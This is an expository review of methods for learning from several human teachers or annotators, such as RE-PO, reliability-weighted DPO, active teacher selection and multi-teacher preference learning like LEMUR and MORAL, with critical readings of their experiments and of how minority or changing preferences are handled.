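Language-model developers often have large datasets of human comparisons but no way to ask the same people again. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Dawid-Skene approach to this setting and built it into several training methods. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

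RE-PO first computes the probability w that a recorded answer is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)),

where p is the language model's current probability that the chosen response really is better, and η is the annotator's estimated reliability. It then trains the model with a weight of w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite choice. The annotator's new reliability is the average w of their answers. For example, if η is 0.9 and p is 0.05, w is about 0.32. An update with these weights pulls p towards 0.32, whereas ordinary training would pull it towards 1, so the doubtful answer changes the model much less.

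Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the data are unlimited and the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. The second condition is strong, because matching those preferences is the purpose of training. In a test with a small model, they treated GPT-4o's judgements as the truth and added known amounts of noise to the labels. The estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities, but the test covered only added errors, not differences in values.

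The most relevant experiment on RE-PO used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. The experiment measured performance with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses against those of a reference model. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the win rates of two models by 2.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the score corrected for response length. With a different judge, the gains were 2.7 to 4.2 points.

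The paper's headline improvement of up to 7.0 points comes from other datasets, which had no annotator identities. Cao and colleagues treated all of those answers as coming from a single annotator, so the improvement can't come from telling annotators apart. Since RE-PO can help without identities, some of the gain on MultiPref may also come from softening doubtful labels, regardless of who gave them. The MultiPref experiment compared RE-PO only with plain DPO, so it can't separate this effect from the benefit of telling annotators apart.

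*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the fuller Dawid-Skene model. Each annotator has a 3 × 3 table with the probability of each recorded answer (first response, second response or tie) for each possible true answer. The table can therefore distinguish an annotator who calls too many ties from one who picks at random. The method drops comparisons that it infers to be ties and weights the rest according to how strongly the reliable annotators agree. Before rescaling, this agreement score is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.03 for a 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable annotators.

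The experiments covered two language models, three training methods and two datasets. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all twelve combinations, by between 0.06 and 11.7 points. Results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, were less consistent, with small losses in two combinations. For DPO on MultiPref with Llama-3-8B, the full method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, it reached only 35.8%, which suggests that the estimates contribute to the gain.

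It's less clear that the weights matter because they identify good annotators. On MultiPref, the method classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, so it also trained on a smaller and less contested set. Huang and colleagues compared it with a filter based on annotators' stated confidence, but that filter removed only 4% of the annotations. Their second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so they used each annotation's position in the list as a substitute, and the method still helped.

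### Whose preference is the true one?

These methods all estimate reliability against one shared answer or reward. This makes sense if teachers are trying to measure the same thing, as with patient records, but teachers can also disagree because they want different things.

Suppose nine teachers want what A wants, one wants what B wanted originally, and all ten follow their own preferences 90% of the time. On questions where the two sides differ, the learner will treat the nine teachers' preference as the truth. It will then estimate that the tenth teacher is right 10% of the time, so it will count that teacher's vote for Gentle as 2.20 of evidence for Fast. This is worse than ignoring the minority view, because expressing that view makes the learner more confident in the opposite.

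If the tenth teacher agrees with the others on 70% of questions, that teacher's estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, with log-odds of 0.66. The tenth teacher's answers therefore count less than a third as much as any other teacher's, even on the questions where all ten agree and the tenth is just as good a judge.

Huang and colleagues address the assumption directly, writing that the inferred preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and describing it as a statistical way to combine conflicting judgements. Their method also trains less on contested comparisons, which should make the model less confident about the majority's view. But the model doesn't learn the minority's view, and annotators' reliability scores still depend on agreement with the inferred answer. Low scores can have other causes too, since on MultiPref Huang and colleagues traced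 scores below 0.4 mainly to annotators who had labelled very few comparisons.

Cao and colleagues define the true preference as the label that would remain without annotation errors. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make RE-PO trust the wrong labels, but this warning doesn't address people with different values. They interpret a group of low-reliability annotators on MultiPref as noisy because the group's answers systematically conflict with the model's developing preferences. Annotators who consistently hold a minority view would produce the same pattern. Higher win rates can't distinguish between these explanations, since one automatic judge applies the same standard to every response. Separate results for the annotators whose feedback was given less weight would be more informative.

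To guard against reversed teachers, Hosseini and colleagues rely mainly on reliable teachers outnumbering them. They suggest using external anchors in future work to remove this dependence. An anchor could be a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the robot broke a glass. Erskine and colleagues' agent already has a partial anchor, because it also learns from a reward in its environment. Anchors can reveal that a teacher misunderstood the buttons, but they can't show whether speed should matter more than gentleness.

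The learner may be able to detect a minority from the teachers' answers if the minority has several members. People who share an unusual preference agree with one another, whereas careless teachers don't agree with anyone much more often than chance would predict. Hosseini and colleagues note that *Crowd-PrefRL* can identify minority viewpoints from the crowd's answers. To tell a lone dissenter from a careless teacher, the learner would have to repeat questions and check whether the answers stay the same. How much influence a minority should then have depends on the learner's aims, not on how reliable the minority's answers are.

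### When a teacher changes

A fixed reliability score also misrepresents a teacher whose preferences drift. Suppose a teacher who is right 90% of the time reverses their preferences halfway through training but remains just as careful. Judged by their original preferences, they are right 90% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second, or 50% overall. Their log-odds of being right are zero, so the learner ignores them, even though each half of their answers is highly informative. If they reverse with a fifth of training left, their average accuracy is 74% and their log-odds are 1.05 instead of 2.20.

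Hosseini and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a scripted teacher reversed its answers at random half the time. Trust in that teacher settled near zero. Because the model has no input for time, it should barely distinguish this teacher from one that reversed all its answers from the halfway point on.

None of the methods by Hosseini, Cao, Huang, Erskine and their colleagues models changes in a teacher's reliability over time, although their estimates of it change during training. RE-PO updates each annotator's reliability estimate with a moving average, but the average follows the order of the training batches, not the dates of the answers. Erskine and colleagues update their estimates as new feedback arrives, but they add the feedback to running totals and assume each teacher has one underlying level of consistency.

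Using only recent answers would make the estimate more responsive, but it wouldn't show why a teacher's answers changed. A teacher who starts guessing will match their old preferences 50% of the time. So will a teacher who changes their mind on half the questions but still answers according to their current preferences 90% of the time. Repeating questions could distinguish the two teachers, because the guesser would give the same answer twice only 50% of the time and the other teacher 82%. The learner should ignore the guesser's answers but use the other teacher's new answers to learn what that teacher now wants.

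## Which teacher should the learner ask?

Reliability weights apply to answers the learner already has, but an interactive learner also decides whom to ask next. The best choice depends on what the learner still needs to find out and what the question costs, so it isn't always the most reliable teacher.

### The value of an answer

A question's value of information is how much the learner expects the answer to reduce its error. The learner can calculate this before asking by predicting how likely each answer is and what it would conclude from each.

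Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use this calculation to choose between teachers. Their learner holds a belief, which gives a probability to every reward function that it considers possible. Before each question, it does the following for every teacher:

1. For each answer the teacher might give, calculate the updated belief.
2. Measure how far that belief would be from the truth, for instance by the squared error of the reward function's weights.
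3. Average the error over all possible answers and all possible truths, using the current belief.

It then asks the teacher with the lowest average error.

Suppose the learner knows that x is better than y and thinks the reward gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A teacher with β = 1 picks x 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so each answer is some evidence about the gap. A teacher with β = 10 is more reliable, but its answer gives the learner almost no information about the size of the gap, because it picks x more than 99% of the time in both cases.

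The situation is different if the learner doesn't know which option is better. The table shows how much, on average, one answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about the gap, measured as variance.

| What the learner wants to know | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 1.8 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is x better by 0.5 or by 2? | 0% | 9% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Is x better by 2 or worse by 2? | 0% | 58% | 90% | 100% |

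For the first question, the ideal β is about 1.8. A teacher with a higher β is more careful and makes too few mistakes for the learner to infer the gap. A teacher with a lower β makes so many mistakes under either gap that the learner can't tell which gap is the true one. For the second question, a higher β is always better.

Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern with bell-shaped beliefs. A teacher with a high β is best when the belief is broad or centred on zero, and one with a lower β is best when the belief is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero. A learner should therefore start by asking careful teachers which options are better, then ask less careful ones to find out by how much.

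In one experiment, a simulated restaurant recommender had to learn three weights, for cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. It had 21 scripted teachers, with rationality β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. Over 100 repetitions, choosing teachers by the value of information gave more accurate beliefs than always asking the most rational teacher, picking one at random or always using β = 1. As expected, the most informative β fell as training went on.

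### When mistakes are informative

The learner can infer the size of a gap from mistakes only if mistakes become rarer as the gap widens. If a teacher presses the wrong button one time in ten regardless of the options, the mistakes don't help the learner estimate the gap. The teachers also have to share a reward. Otherwise, a few votes for y might come from someone who really prefers y, and the learner would wrongly conclude that x is only slightly better.

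Barnett and colleagues assume that each teacher's β is fixed and known to the learner. A learner that doesn't know β can't tell how large any single gap is, but it can still compare the gaps between different options, because the same β applies to all of one teacher's answers.

Finally, the size of the gap between the options has to matter. If the robot can choose Fast or Gentle directly, it only needs to know which is better. The size matters when the robot chooses between actions with uncertain results, or decides whether a better result would justify asking another question.

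### When asking uses up a turn

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, add those costs in a model called the Hidden Utility Bandit. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The model has three parts:

- Items, each with a utility that the agent cannot see.
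- Arms, which produce items at random with fixed but unknown probabilities.
- Teachers, each with a known β and a known cost per question. All of them share the same utilities.

At each step, the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees the resulting item and receives the item's utility, but doesn't observe that utility. If it asks a teacher, it incurs the cost and gets a comparison of two random items. It aims to maximise its total utility, with later utility discounted.

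In the paper's main example, a system recommends machine-learning conferences to a student. The items are types of paper, the arms are conferences and the teachers are professors.

| | Applications | Benchmarks | Theory | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the student | 8 | 5 | 1 | |
| Share of papers at ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| Share of papers at ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
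| Share of papers at AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

ICLR is the best choice here. But if application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, ICLR would average 5.0 and ICML 5.2. The three types of paper would still be in the same order, so a professor's comparisons between them can't distinguish these cases, even if the professor never makes a mistake. The system doesn't need exact utilities, however, because ICLR beats ICML whenever the gap between applications and benchmarks is more than a third of the gap between benchmarks and theory.

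Even a free question uses up one of the agent's turns. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the system currently recommends ICML. The agent gives up 5.6 now by asking a question first, but switching permanently to ICLR from the next step would be worth 99 more than staying with ICML. The question is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 6% chance of leading to that switch. This threshold ignores any later questions, which could make the first answer more useful.

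Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), takes later questions into account, whereas Barnett and colleagues' rule looks only one question ahead and has no arms or costs. ATS treats the utilities and the arms' probabilities as a hidden state and keeps a belief about them. At each step, it draws possible states from this belief and simulates sequences of pulls and questions in each. It then takes the action with the highest estimated long-run utility, and updates its belief when it sees an item or gets an answer. With enough simulations per step, its choices approach the best possible ones for its current belief.

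### Two tests of Active Teacher Selection

The conference experiment had three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and asking them questions carried no penalty. Freedman and colleagues ran each algorithm 25 times on each of 20 versions of the task, with 1,000 steps per run. The comparison algorithms included "naive" learners, which pulled arms and asked questions at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities once, and then always chose the conference that looked best.

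ATS earned the most discounted utility and estimated the utilities most accurately. It asked fewer questions than the naive learners at the start but kept asking throughout. Both ATS and the naive learners chose the best conference about twice as often as a system that recommended conferences at random. When ATS could choose when to ask but was assigned a random professor each time, it did much worse and chose all three conferences about equally often.

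The naive learners, though, estimated utilities from the professor with β = 0.01, who picks applications over theory only 51.7% of the time despite a utility gap of 7. It's unclear how these learners found the best conference so often. A naive learner that used the accurate professor would have been a fairer comparison.

The experiment also provides little evidence that an unreliable teacher's mistakes are useful. To tell whether applications are worth 8 or 6, the system would have to distinguish a professor who prefers them to benchmarks 50.75% of the time from one who does so 50.25% of the time. That would take about 10,000 answers just for the difference to be as large as the typical random variation, and each run had only 1,000 steps. The advantage of choosing a professor therefore probably came from asking the accurate one.

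In the second application, the arms were COVID-19 vaccine A, COVID-19 vaccine B and no vaccine, and the "teachers" were medical tests. The items were symptoms, with utilities of 8 for none, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. Average utility was 7.5 with vaccine A, 5.75 with vaccine B and 5.0 with no vaccine.

| Test | β | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 |
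| PCR test | 2.54 | $62 |

ATS identified vaccine A with few tests. The naive learners also identified it, but lost too much utility to testing. A system that chose arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than ATS, though it never learned which vaccine was best. A test reduced utility mainly by using up a turn, in which a randomly chosen arm would have earned 6.1 units on average. The deduction for a PCR test itself was smaller, at 0.31 units in Freedman and colleagues' table or 3.1 by the scale in their text, although they suggest that the random system did well because it avoided large deductions for testing.

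Both tasks were small enough for the learner to track its belief over a grid of possible utilities. With a neural reward model, it would have to approximate that belief. Freedman and colleagues also warn that if reliability estimates are biased against a group of people, the learner may rarely ask them anything. This would make the problem of minority views worse, because the learner would have fewer answers to correct its estimate.

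### Choosing questions for a crowd

A learner can also improve its feedback by choosing better questions. In Erskine and colleagues' method, the agent calculates after each episode the probability p that each action it took was the best of the N available. It then asks every teacher about the same actions, those with the highest uncertainty score. This score peaks at p = 1/N, where the agent has no more reason to choose that action than any other.

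The tests used four simulated trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. One task was to control the blood glucose of virtual diabetes patients. The table shows the percentage of time that glucose stayed in the target range during training.

| Patient | No feedback | Random questions | Uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
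| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, but choosing which questions to ask added five to eight percentage points. It helped most on maps where the agent had to pass through particular squares, and made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. This makes sense because the agent loses nothing by being unsure which of several equally good actions is best.

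Uncertainty can also guide what the agent tries next. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that trains several reward models on the same feedback and gets a bonus for behaviour the models disagree about. The bonus made learning more efficient on simulated robot-arm tasks.

*When Oracles Go Wrong* (Sheidlower and Short, 2021) introduces M-TAPS, an algorithm that uses disagreement between teachers. It is designed for tasks with several good solutions, where teachers may prefer different ones. For example, if teacher A advises the robot to go around the left of the table and teacher B advises the right, the robot can learn both routes and still has one if a chair blocks the other. Averaging their advice might send the robot into the table. The paper reports that M-TAPS makes agents significantly more robust and lets them adopt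 a teacher's preferences quickly.

### Advice when the goal moves

When teachers advise an agent on which action to take, the breadth of their experience matters as well as their reliability. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to clean a table and then used some of them to teach others. The robot that earned the highest total reward during training, 333, had specialised in the shorter of two ways to clean the table and had never seen some situations. An all-round robot earned −13 but had practised both ways about equally. Learners advised by the all-round robot earned more and improved faster than those advised by a specialist, presumably because the all-round robot could still give useful advice when they departed from the usual sequence of actions.

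Poor advice can also be worse than none. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan and colleagues, 2016) derives bounds on an agent's losses that show when this happens. Mesto and Cruz looked for such a limit in experiments in a grid world where the goal moved every ten episodes.

They trained five specialist teachers, one for each corner of the grid and one for the centre. The goal cycled through these positions, and the learner consulted the specialist for the current one. Availability was the chance that the teacher gave advice at a given step, and accuracy was the chance that the advice was right. Each took one of five values from 0.2 to 1.0, which gave 25 settings, with 50 runs of 1,000 episodes each.

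| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Success rate | Recovery after the goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teachers | −15.83 | 18.1% | None |
| 0.2 each | −14.85 | 18.1% | None within ten episodes |
| 0.6 each | 0.45 | 52.3% | 4–5 episodes |
| 1.0 each | 9.23 | 85.0% | 2–3 episodes |

Mesto and Cruz conclude that both availability and accuracy have to be at least about 0.6. They did not test any values between 0.4 and 0.6, so the thresholds could be anywhere in that range.

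The accuracy threshold also depends on their definition of wrong advice, which was always the worst possible action. On an open grid, the best action brings the agent one square closer to the goal and the worst takes it one square further away. With accuracy ω, an advised step therefore brings it 2ω − 1 squares closer on average. This is +0.2 at an accuracy of 0.6, 0 at 0.5 and −0.2 at 0.4. If wrong advice were a random move instead, it would do little harm on average, and even an accuracy of 0.4 could help.

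The experiment doesn't test whether the learner can detect a change. The learner needs the goal's location to choose the right specialist, whereas the agent without teachers had to discover each move by itself. When the teachers are always available and accurate, the learner follows the right specialist at every step, so its success depends on the specialist's knowledge rather than its own learning. It's unclear why it would need even two or three episodes to recover from a change.

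The reported improvement of 159% is not very meaningful either, because the baseline was negative. Average reward rose by 25.06, from −15.83 to 9.23, and 25.06 is about 158% of 15.83. Adding 20 points to every episode's reward would leave the agents' ranking unchanged but raise the improvement to 601%. The success rates are easier to interpret, but the 85.0% rate doesn't fit the average reward of 9.23. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and every other step costs 0.1, so an agent that succeeds in 85% of episodes can average at most 8.5. The two figures may come from different sets of episodes.

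### The preference for a "conservative" teacher

Mesto and Cruz claim that learners prefer cautious teachers who offer low rewards. They tested this in a separate experiment with a fixed goal and five teachers, each trained with different rewards. The learner always chose the teacher with the highest total reward so far.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step | Share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
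| High reward | +100 | −0.1 | 1.49% |
| Low penalty | +10 | −0.01 | 5.35% for these three together |
| Balanced | +10 | −0.1 | |
| High penalty | +10 | −1.0 | |
| Conservative | +5 | −0.05 | 93.16% |

They attribute the preference for the conservative teacher to its small step penalty. Learners fail often at first, so a teacher with a small penalty gets ahead by losing less, and the learner then keeps choosing it. But if this were the reason, learners should have preferred the low-penalty teacher, which has an even smaller penalty and twice the reward at the goal. A successful 20-step route would give a total reward of 9.8 with the low-penalty teacher and 4.0 with the conservative one. For 100 steps without reaching the goal, the totals would be −1 and −5, before any penalty for running out of time.

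The teachers also differed in where they started during training and how often they tried random actions, so the preference may have had nothing to do with caution. A rule based on total reward can favour whichever teacher gets ahead early, because a teacher the learner rarely chooses has little chance to catch up. Mesto and Cruz write that the preference persists under concept drift, but the goal did not move in this experiment.

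### After a teacher changes

A total-reward rule would respond slowly to a change. Suppose one teacher has 800 points and the runner-up has 100. If the first teacher's advice now loses the learner 5 points per episode, the learner will follow it for another 140 episodes, until the two totals are equal. An average over recent episodes would respond sooner, but it would also react more to bad luck.

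Matching teachers to goals avoids this delay when the goal moves and the learner knows where it is. It doesn't help if a teacher changes, because the learner would still label a teacher the top-left corner specialist after that teacher started sending the robot elsewhere.

Voting can also fail when goals change. *The Consensus Paradox* (Mesto and Cruz, 2026) tested an agent guided by four expert teachers in a grid world with changing goals. The methods that produced the most agreement between teachers succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% when the agent chose a teacher at random. The difference is small, but Mesto and Cruz's explanation is plausible. If votes count in proportion to confidence, teachers who are still confident about the old goal can outvote those who know the new one.

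A less obvious weakness of Barnett and colleagues' rule is that the learner turns to less rational teachers as its belief narrows, and their answers are the least useful for noticing a change. If x is better than y by 2, a teacher with β = 0.5 will still pick y 27% of the time, so that answer is little evidence of a change. A teacher with β = 4 would pick y only about 0.03% of the time, so even one such answer would suggest that something had changed. But by then the learner has largely stopped asking the more rational teacher, and once its belief is narrow enough, it stops asking questions entirely.

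ATS keeps asking questions but assumes that utilities never change, so it weighs new answers together with all the old ones and may treat a real change as a run of mistakes. Erskine and colleagues' agent asks mainly about actions whose value is uncertain, so it may miss a change in a preference it is no longer uncertain about. M-TAPS is designed to adopt a teacher's preferences quickly, which should help, but fast adaptation also requires some protection against mistaken answers.

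The learner's belief has to allow for possible changes if the value of information is to reflect them. Suppose the robot assumes a 1% chance each week that B changes their mind about Fast and Gentle. After 26 weeks without asking, the chance that B has done so at least once is 23%. A question that was worthless the day after B last answered it may then be worth asking again, and it is better to ask B than a more reliable teacher who wants something else.

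## What should the learner aim for when teachers want different things?

A and B want different things, so even if both answer carefully and neither changes their mind, more questions won't settle what the robot should do. The learner needs a rule for choosing one behavior based on both their utilities. The table shows several such rules applied to the household robot, using B's original weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on gentleness.

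| Rule | What the robot does | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Fast | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| Generalized Gini | Middle | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Maximin | Middle | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Maximin, if the robot can alternate | Fast 40% of the time, Gentle 60% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Personalisation | Fast for A, Gentle for B | 9.2 | 7.8 |

The table omits pooling because it doesn't favor any policy here. If A and B answer equally often and always pick the option they prefer, their votes cancel on every pair of policies, and a few extra answers from either teacher would decide the result.

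### Averages and the worst-off teacher

Averaging picks Fast because its mean utility is 6.5, compared with 6.0 for each of the others. Maximin picks the policy with the highest minimum utility across the two teachers. The minimum is 3.8 for Fast, 4.2 for Gentle and 6.0 for Middle, so maximin picks Middle. This protects B, but maximin can be extreme. It would choose a policy that gives both teachers 6.0 over one that gives one teacher 5.9 and the other 100.

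The Generalized Gini formula is a compromise between the two. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and adds them with weights that halve at each step. With two teachers, the worse-off one gets a weight of 2/3 and the other 1/3. With three, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Fast scores 2/3 × 3.8 + 1/3 × 9.2 = 5.6, Gentle scores 5.4 and Middle scores 6.0.

Halving the weights is a convention. Equal weights would turn the formula into averaging, and a weight of 1 on the lowest utility would turn it into maximin. The robot's choice switches from Fast to Middle once the worse-off teacher's weight exceeds about 0.59, so whoever sets the weights makes the ethical decision.

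### What weighting the teachers cannot reach

Many methods give each teacher a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. No choice of weights makes Middle the best option. Fast scores highest if A's weight is above 4/9, and Gentle scores highest if it is below. At exactly 4/9, Fast and Gentle both score 6.2, more than Middle's 6.0. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) defines the convex coverage set as the Pareto-optimal policies that are optimal under some linear weighting. Here it contains Fast and Gentle but not Middle, even though neither is better than Middle for both teachers.

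Alternating can be better for both. If the robot uses Fast 40% of the time, A gets 0.4 × 9.2 + 0.6 × 4.2 = 6.2 on average, and B gets 0.4 × 3.8 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 6.2. But this helps only if A and B care about their averages, because each day one of them gets 4.2 or less. If the household cares about the worse-off person each day, alternating averages 0.4 × 3.8 + 0.6 × 4.2 = 4.04, while Middle scores 6.0.

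A designer can also maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen minimum, or floor, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) do in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If the robot must give both teachers at least 5.0 on average, the best plan is to use Fast 70% of the time and Gentle 30%, which gives A 7.7 and B 5.0. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. Here, B's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.625 while A's stays at 0.5, and with these weights Fast and Gentle have equal weighted totals.

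### Whose scale?

All of these rules compare one person's utility with another's, but comparisons of behaviour don't provide a common scale for doing so. Doubling all of B's utilities and halving B's β would leave B's answers unchanged, but the average would then favour Gentle (9.9) over Fast (8.4).

Maximin also requires the teachers' utilities to share a zero point. Subtracting 3 from each of B's utilities would make them 0.8 for Fast, 4.8 for Gentle and 3.0 for Middle. B would still give the same answers, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between utilities, but maximin would pick Gentle instead of Middle.

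The learner therefore has to fix the scale by convention. Peschl and colleagues divide each teacher's learned reward by the return that an agent imitating that teacher earns. Wojtowicz and colleagues define zero as the welfare from choosing between two options at random. Both conventions are reasonable, but neither shows that a point of utility matters equally to A and B.

### Keeping the options open

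The learner doesn't have to choose a compromise if it can behave differently for A and B. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, personalises behaviour to each user. As Adikari and colleagues describe it, the reward model takes an extra input, a hidden code that represents the user, and the learner infers this code from a few of the user's answers. The model can therefore apply what it learns from one user to others with similar preferences.

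Personalisation works well when the robot knows whom it is serving and its behaviour affects only that person. In a shared kitchen, what the robot does for A also affects B.

Another approach is to train a set of policies with different trade-offs and let people choose between them later. This is useful if the balance between teachers may change, but it postpones the decision about what to do when the teachers have to share.

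### How LEMUR works

*LEMUR* takes this second approach. It trains on several teachers' comparisons as follows:

1. The agent explores on its own for 50,000 to 100,000 steps. It earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited.
2. The learner shows each teacher pairs of 50-step clips from this exploration and asks which is better.
3. The learner fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. The models share no parameters, so A's answers can't affect the model of B.
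4. The learner trains six policies, each with its own weights for how much the teachers count. Each policy maximises the weighted sum of the teachers' predicted rewards. The policies' weights start evenly spaced and then shift to keep the policies both good and varied.
5. At regular intervals, the learner asks more questions, refits the reward models and resumes training.

In the main version, each teacher's reward model predicts a separate score for each objective. Answers based on fixed weights would reveal only one weighted sum of those scores, so LEMUR varies the weights slightly from question to question. For example, if a teacher's usual weight on speed is 0.6, the weight for each question is typically within about 0.09 of that. The scripted teacher answers according to the question's weights, which the learner knows.

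A person would struggle to answer as if speed had a weight of exactly 0.55, but LEMUR doesn't depend on such precision. Adikari and colleagues also tested a version that gave each teacher three ordinary reward models, which didn't use the teacher's weights. On a simulated running task, this version still learned good compromises, although the main version scored higher and varied less between runs.

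LEMUR keeps querying teachers during training, but every clip comes from the initial exploration, so teachers never judge what the trained policies do. This loses one of the main benefits of an interactive loop.

### LEMUR's results

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks, each with two scripted teachers. They compared it with five alternatives:

- pooling all the answers
- averaging the teachers' learned rewards
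- MORAL
- FPbRL, which optimises a Generalized Gini score
- PbMORL, which also trains six policies but fits one reward model to all teachers' answers

LEMUR came closest overall to an oracle trained on the teachers' true utilities. PbMORL is the most informative comparison because it also produces a set of policies. The table shows both methods' hypervolume, which measures how good and varied a set of policies is, with the standard deviation between runs.

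| Task | What the teachers disagree about | LEMUR | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | Which engine's fuel to save | 11,000 ± 350 | 10,900 ± 570 |
| MO-Hopper | Speed, or height and energy | 3.67 million ± 0.28 million | 2.27 million ± 0.03 million |
| MO-Cheetah | Speed or effort | 48.6 million ± 1.3 million | 49.0 million ± 1.2 million |
| MO-MetaWorld (closing a drawer) | Progress or effort | 2.4 million ± 1.0 million | 3.0 million ± 2.3 million |

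LEMUR has a clear advantage only on MO-Hopper, where its reward models were also much better than PbMORL's. The rank correlation between predicted and true rewards there was 0.95 for LEMUR and 0.51 for PbMORL, compared with 0.71 and 0.70 on MO-Cheetah. Separate reward models therefore seem to help on some tasks, but these results don't show a general advantage in hypervolume.

LEMUR's advantage is larger in the learning curves, but these use the best recent return for each teacher from any policy in the set. By this measure, a set containing Fast and Gentle would score 9.2 for A and 7.8 for B, although no single policy achieves both. The measure is suitable when each teacher can have their own policy, but it overstates what they get if they have to share one.

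A separate test on MO-Cheetah partly addresses this by scoring both teachers on the same run. The best run from LEMUR's policies had a Generalized Gini score of 4,886 ± 412, compared with 3,313 ± 929 for PbMORL, so LEMUR's policies included a better compromise between the teachers on this task. Adikari and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the other three tasks.

MO-Cheetah also tests only mild conflict between teachers. The first teacher weights speed at 0.6 and effort at 0.4, and the second reverses these weights. One policy that Adikari and colleagues evaluated scored 2,332 on the first teacher's utility and 1,485 on the second's. Solving the two weighted sums shows that the policy earned about 4,025 points for speed and lost only about 208 for effort, so both teachers' scores depended mainly on speed.

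The experiments also included stronger conflicts, up to one teacher weighting the two objectives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other weighting them 0.1 and 0.9. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the oracle scores 1, LEMUR stayed above 0.9 for both teachers on MO-Cheetah. On MO-Hopper, it reached 81–87% of the oracle's return at the standard level of conflict and 86–97% at a harder one. It also stayed close to the oracle with three and four teachers. These results are better evidence than the standard MO-Cheetah test that LEMUR can handle disagreement.

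The failure of averaging is harder to interpret. The agent that maximised the average of the two learned rewards made almost no progress on any task. A more likely cause than averaging itself is that this agent trained alone, whereas LEMUR's six policies share their experience, which Adikari and colleagues found to be important. They instead blame the information lost when conflicting rewards are combined into one number. But an average is a weighted sum with equal weights, and some of LEMUR's policies start with weights close to that. If those policies can learn, averaging alone doesn't explain the failure.

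LEMUR performed reasonably well on MO-Cheetah with up to 15% of the teachers' answers reversed, while PbMORL's performance fell. The standard setup used 3,900 questions per teacher on this task, but 260 were enough to learn adequate policies.

### The human trial and LEMUR's limits

In a small trial, two of the paper's authors acted as the teachers on MO-Cheetah. One preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 questions over eight sessions, which took less than half an hour in total.

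An agent trained only on the first teacher's answers ran with long, bounding strides, while one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR learned a set that included a gait that Adikari and colleagues judged balanced. The trial shows that the method can work with human answers, but the teachers knew the method and followed assigned goals, and there were no independent participants for comparison.

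LEMUR also assumes that each teacher's weights on the objectives stay fixed. If B's weight on speed rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the learner will keep using B's old weights. Even if it were given the new weights, its predicted scores might be unreliable. With LEMUR's standard setting, almost all of B's questions would use speed weights below 0.4, and Adikari and colleagues say that the model learns the separate scores only near the weights it was trained on.

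### MORAL: learn the rewards, then the balance

MORAL is an earlier method that produces one policy instead of a set. The learner first infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations of the task. It then keeps these functions fixed and learns how much each one should count.

The method starts by treating all weightings as equally likely and trains the agent on their average. It then collects a comparison between two of the agent's runs, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to update the probability of each weighting, and trains the agent on the new average. Each pair of runs is meant to be one where either answer would rule out many weightings.

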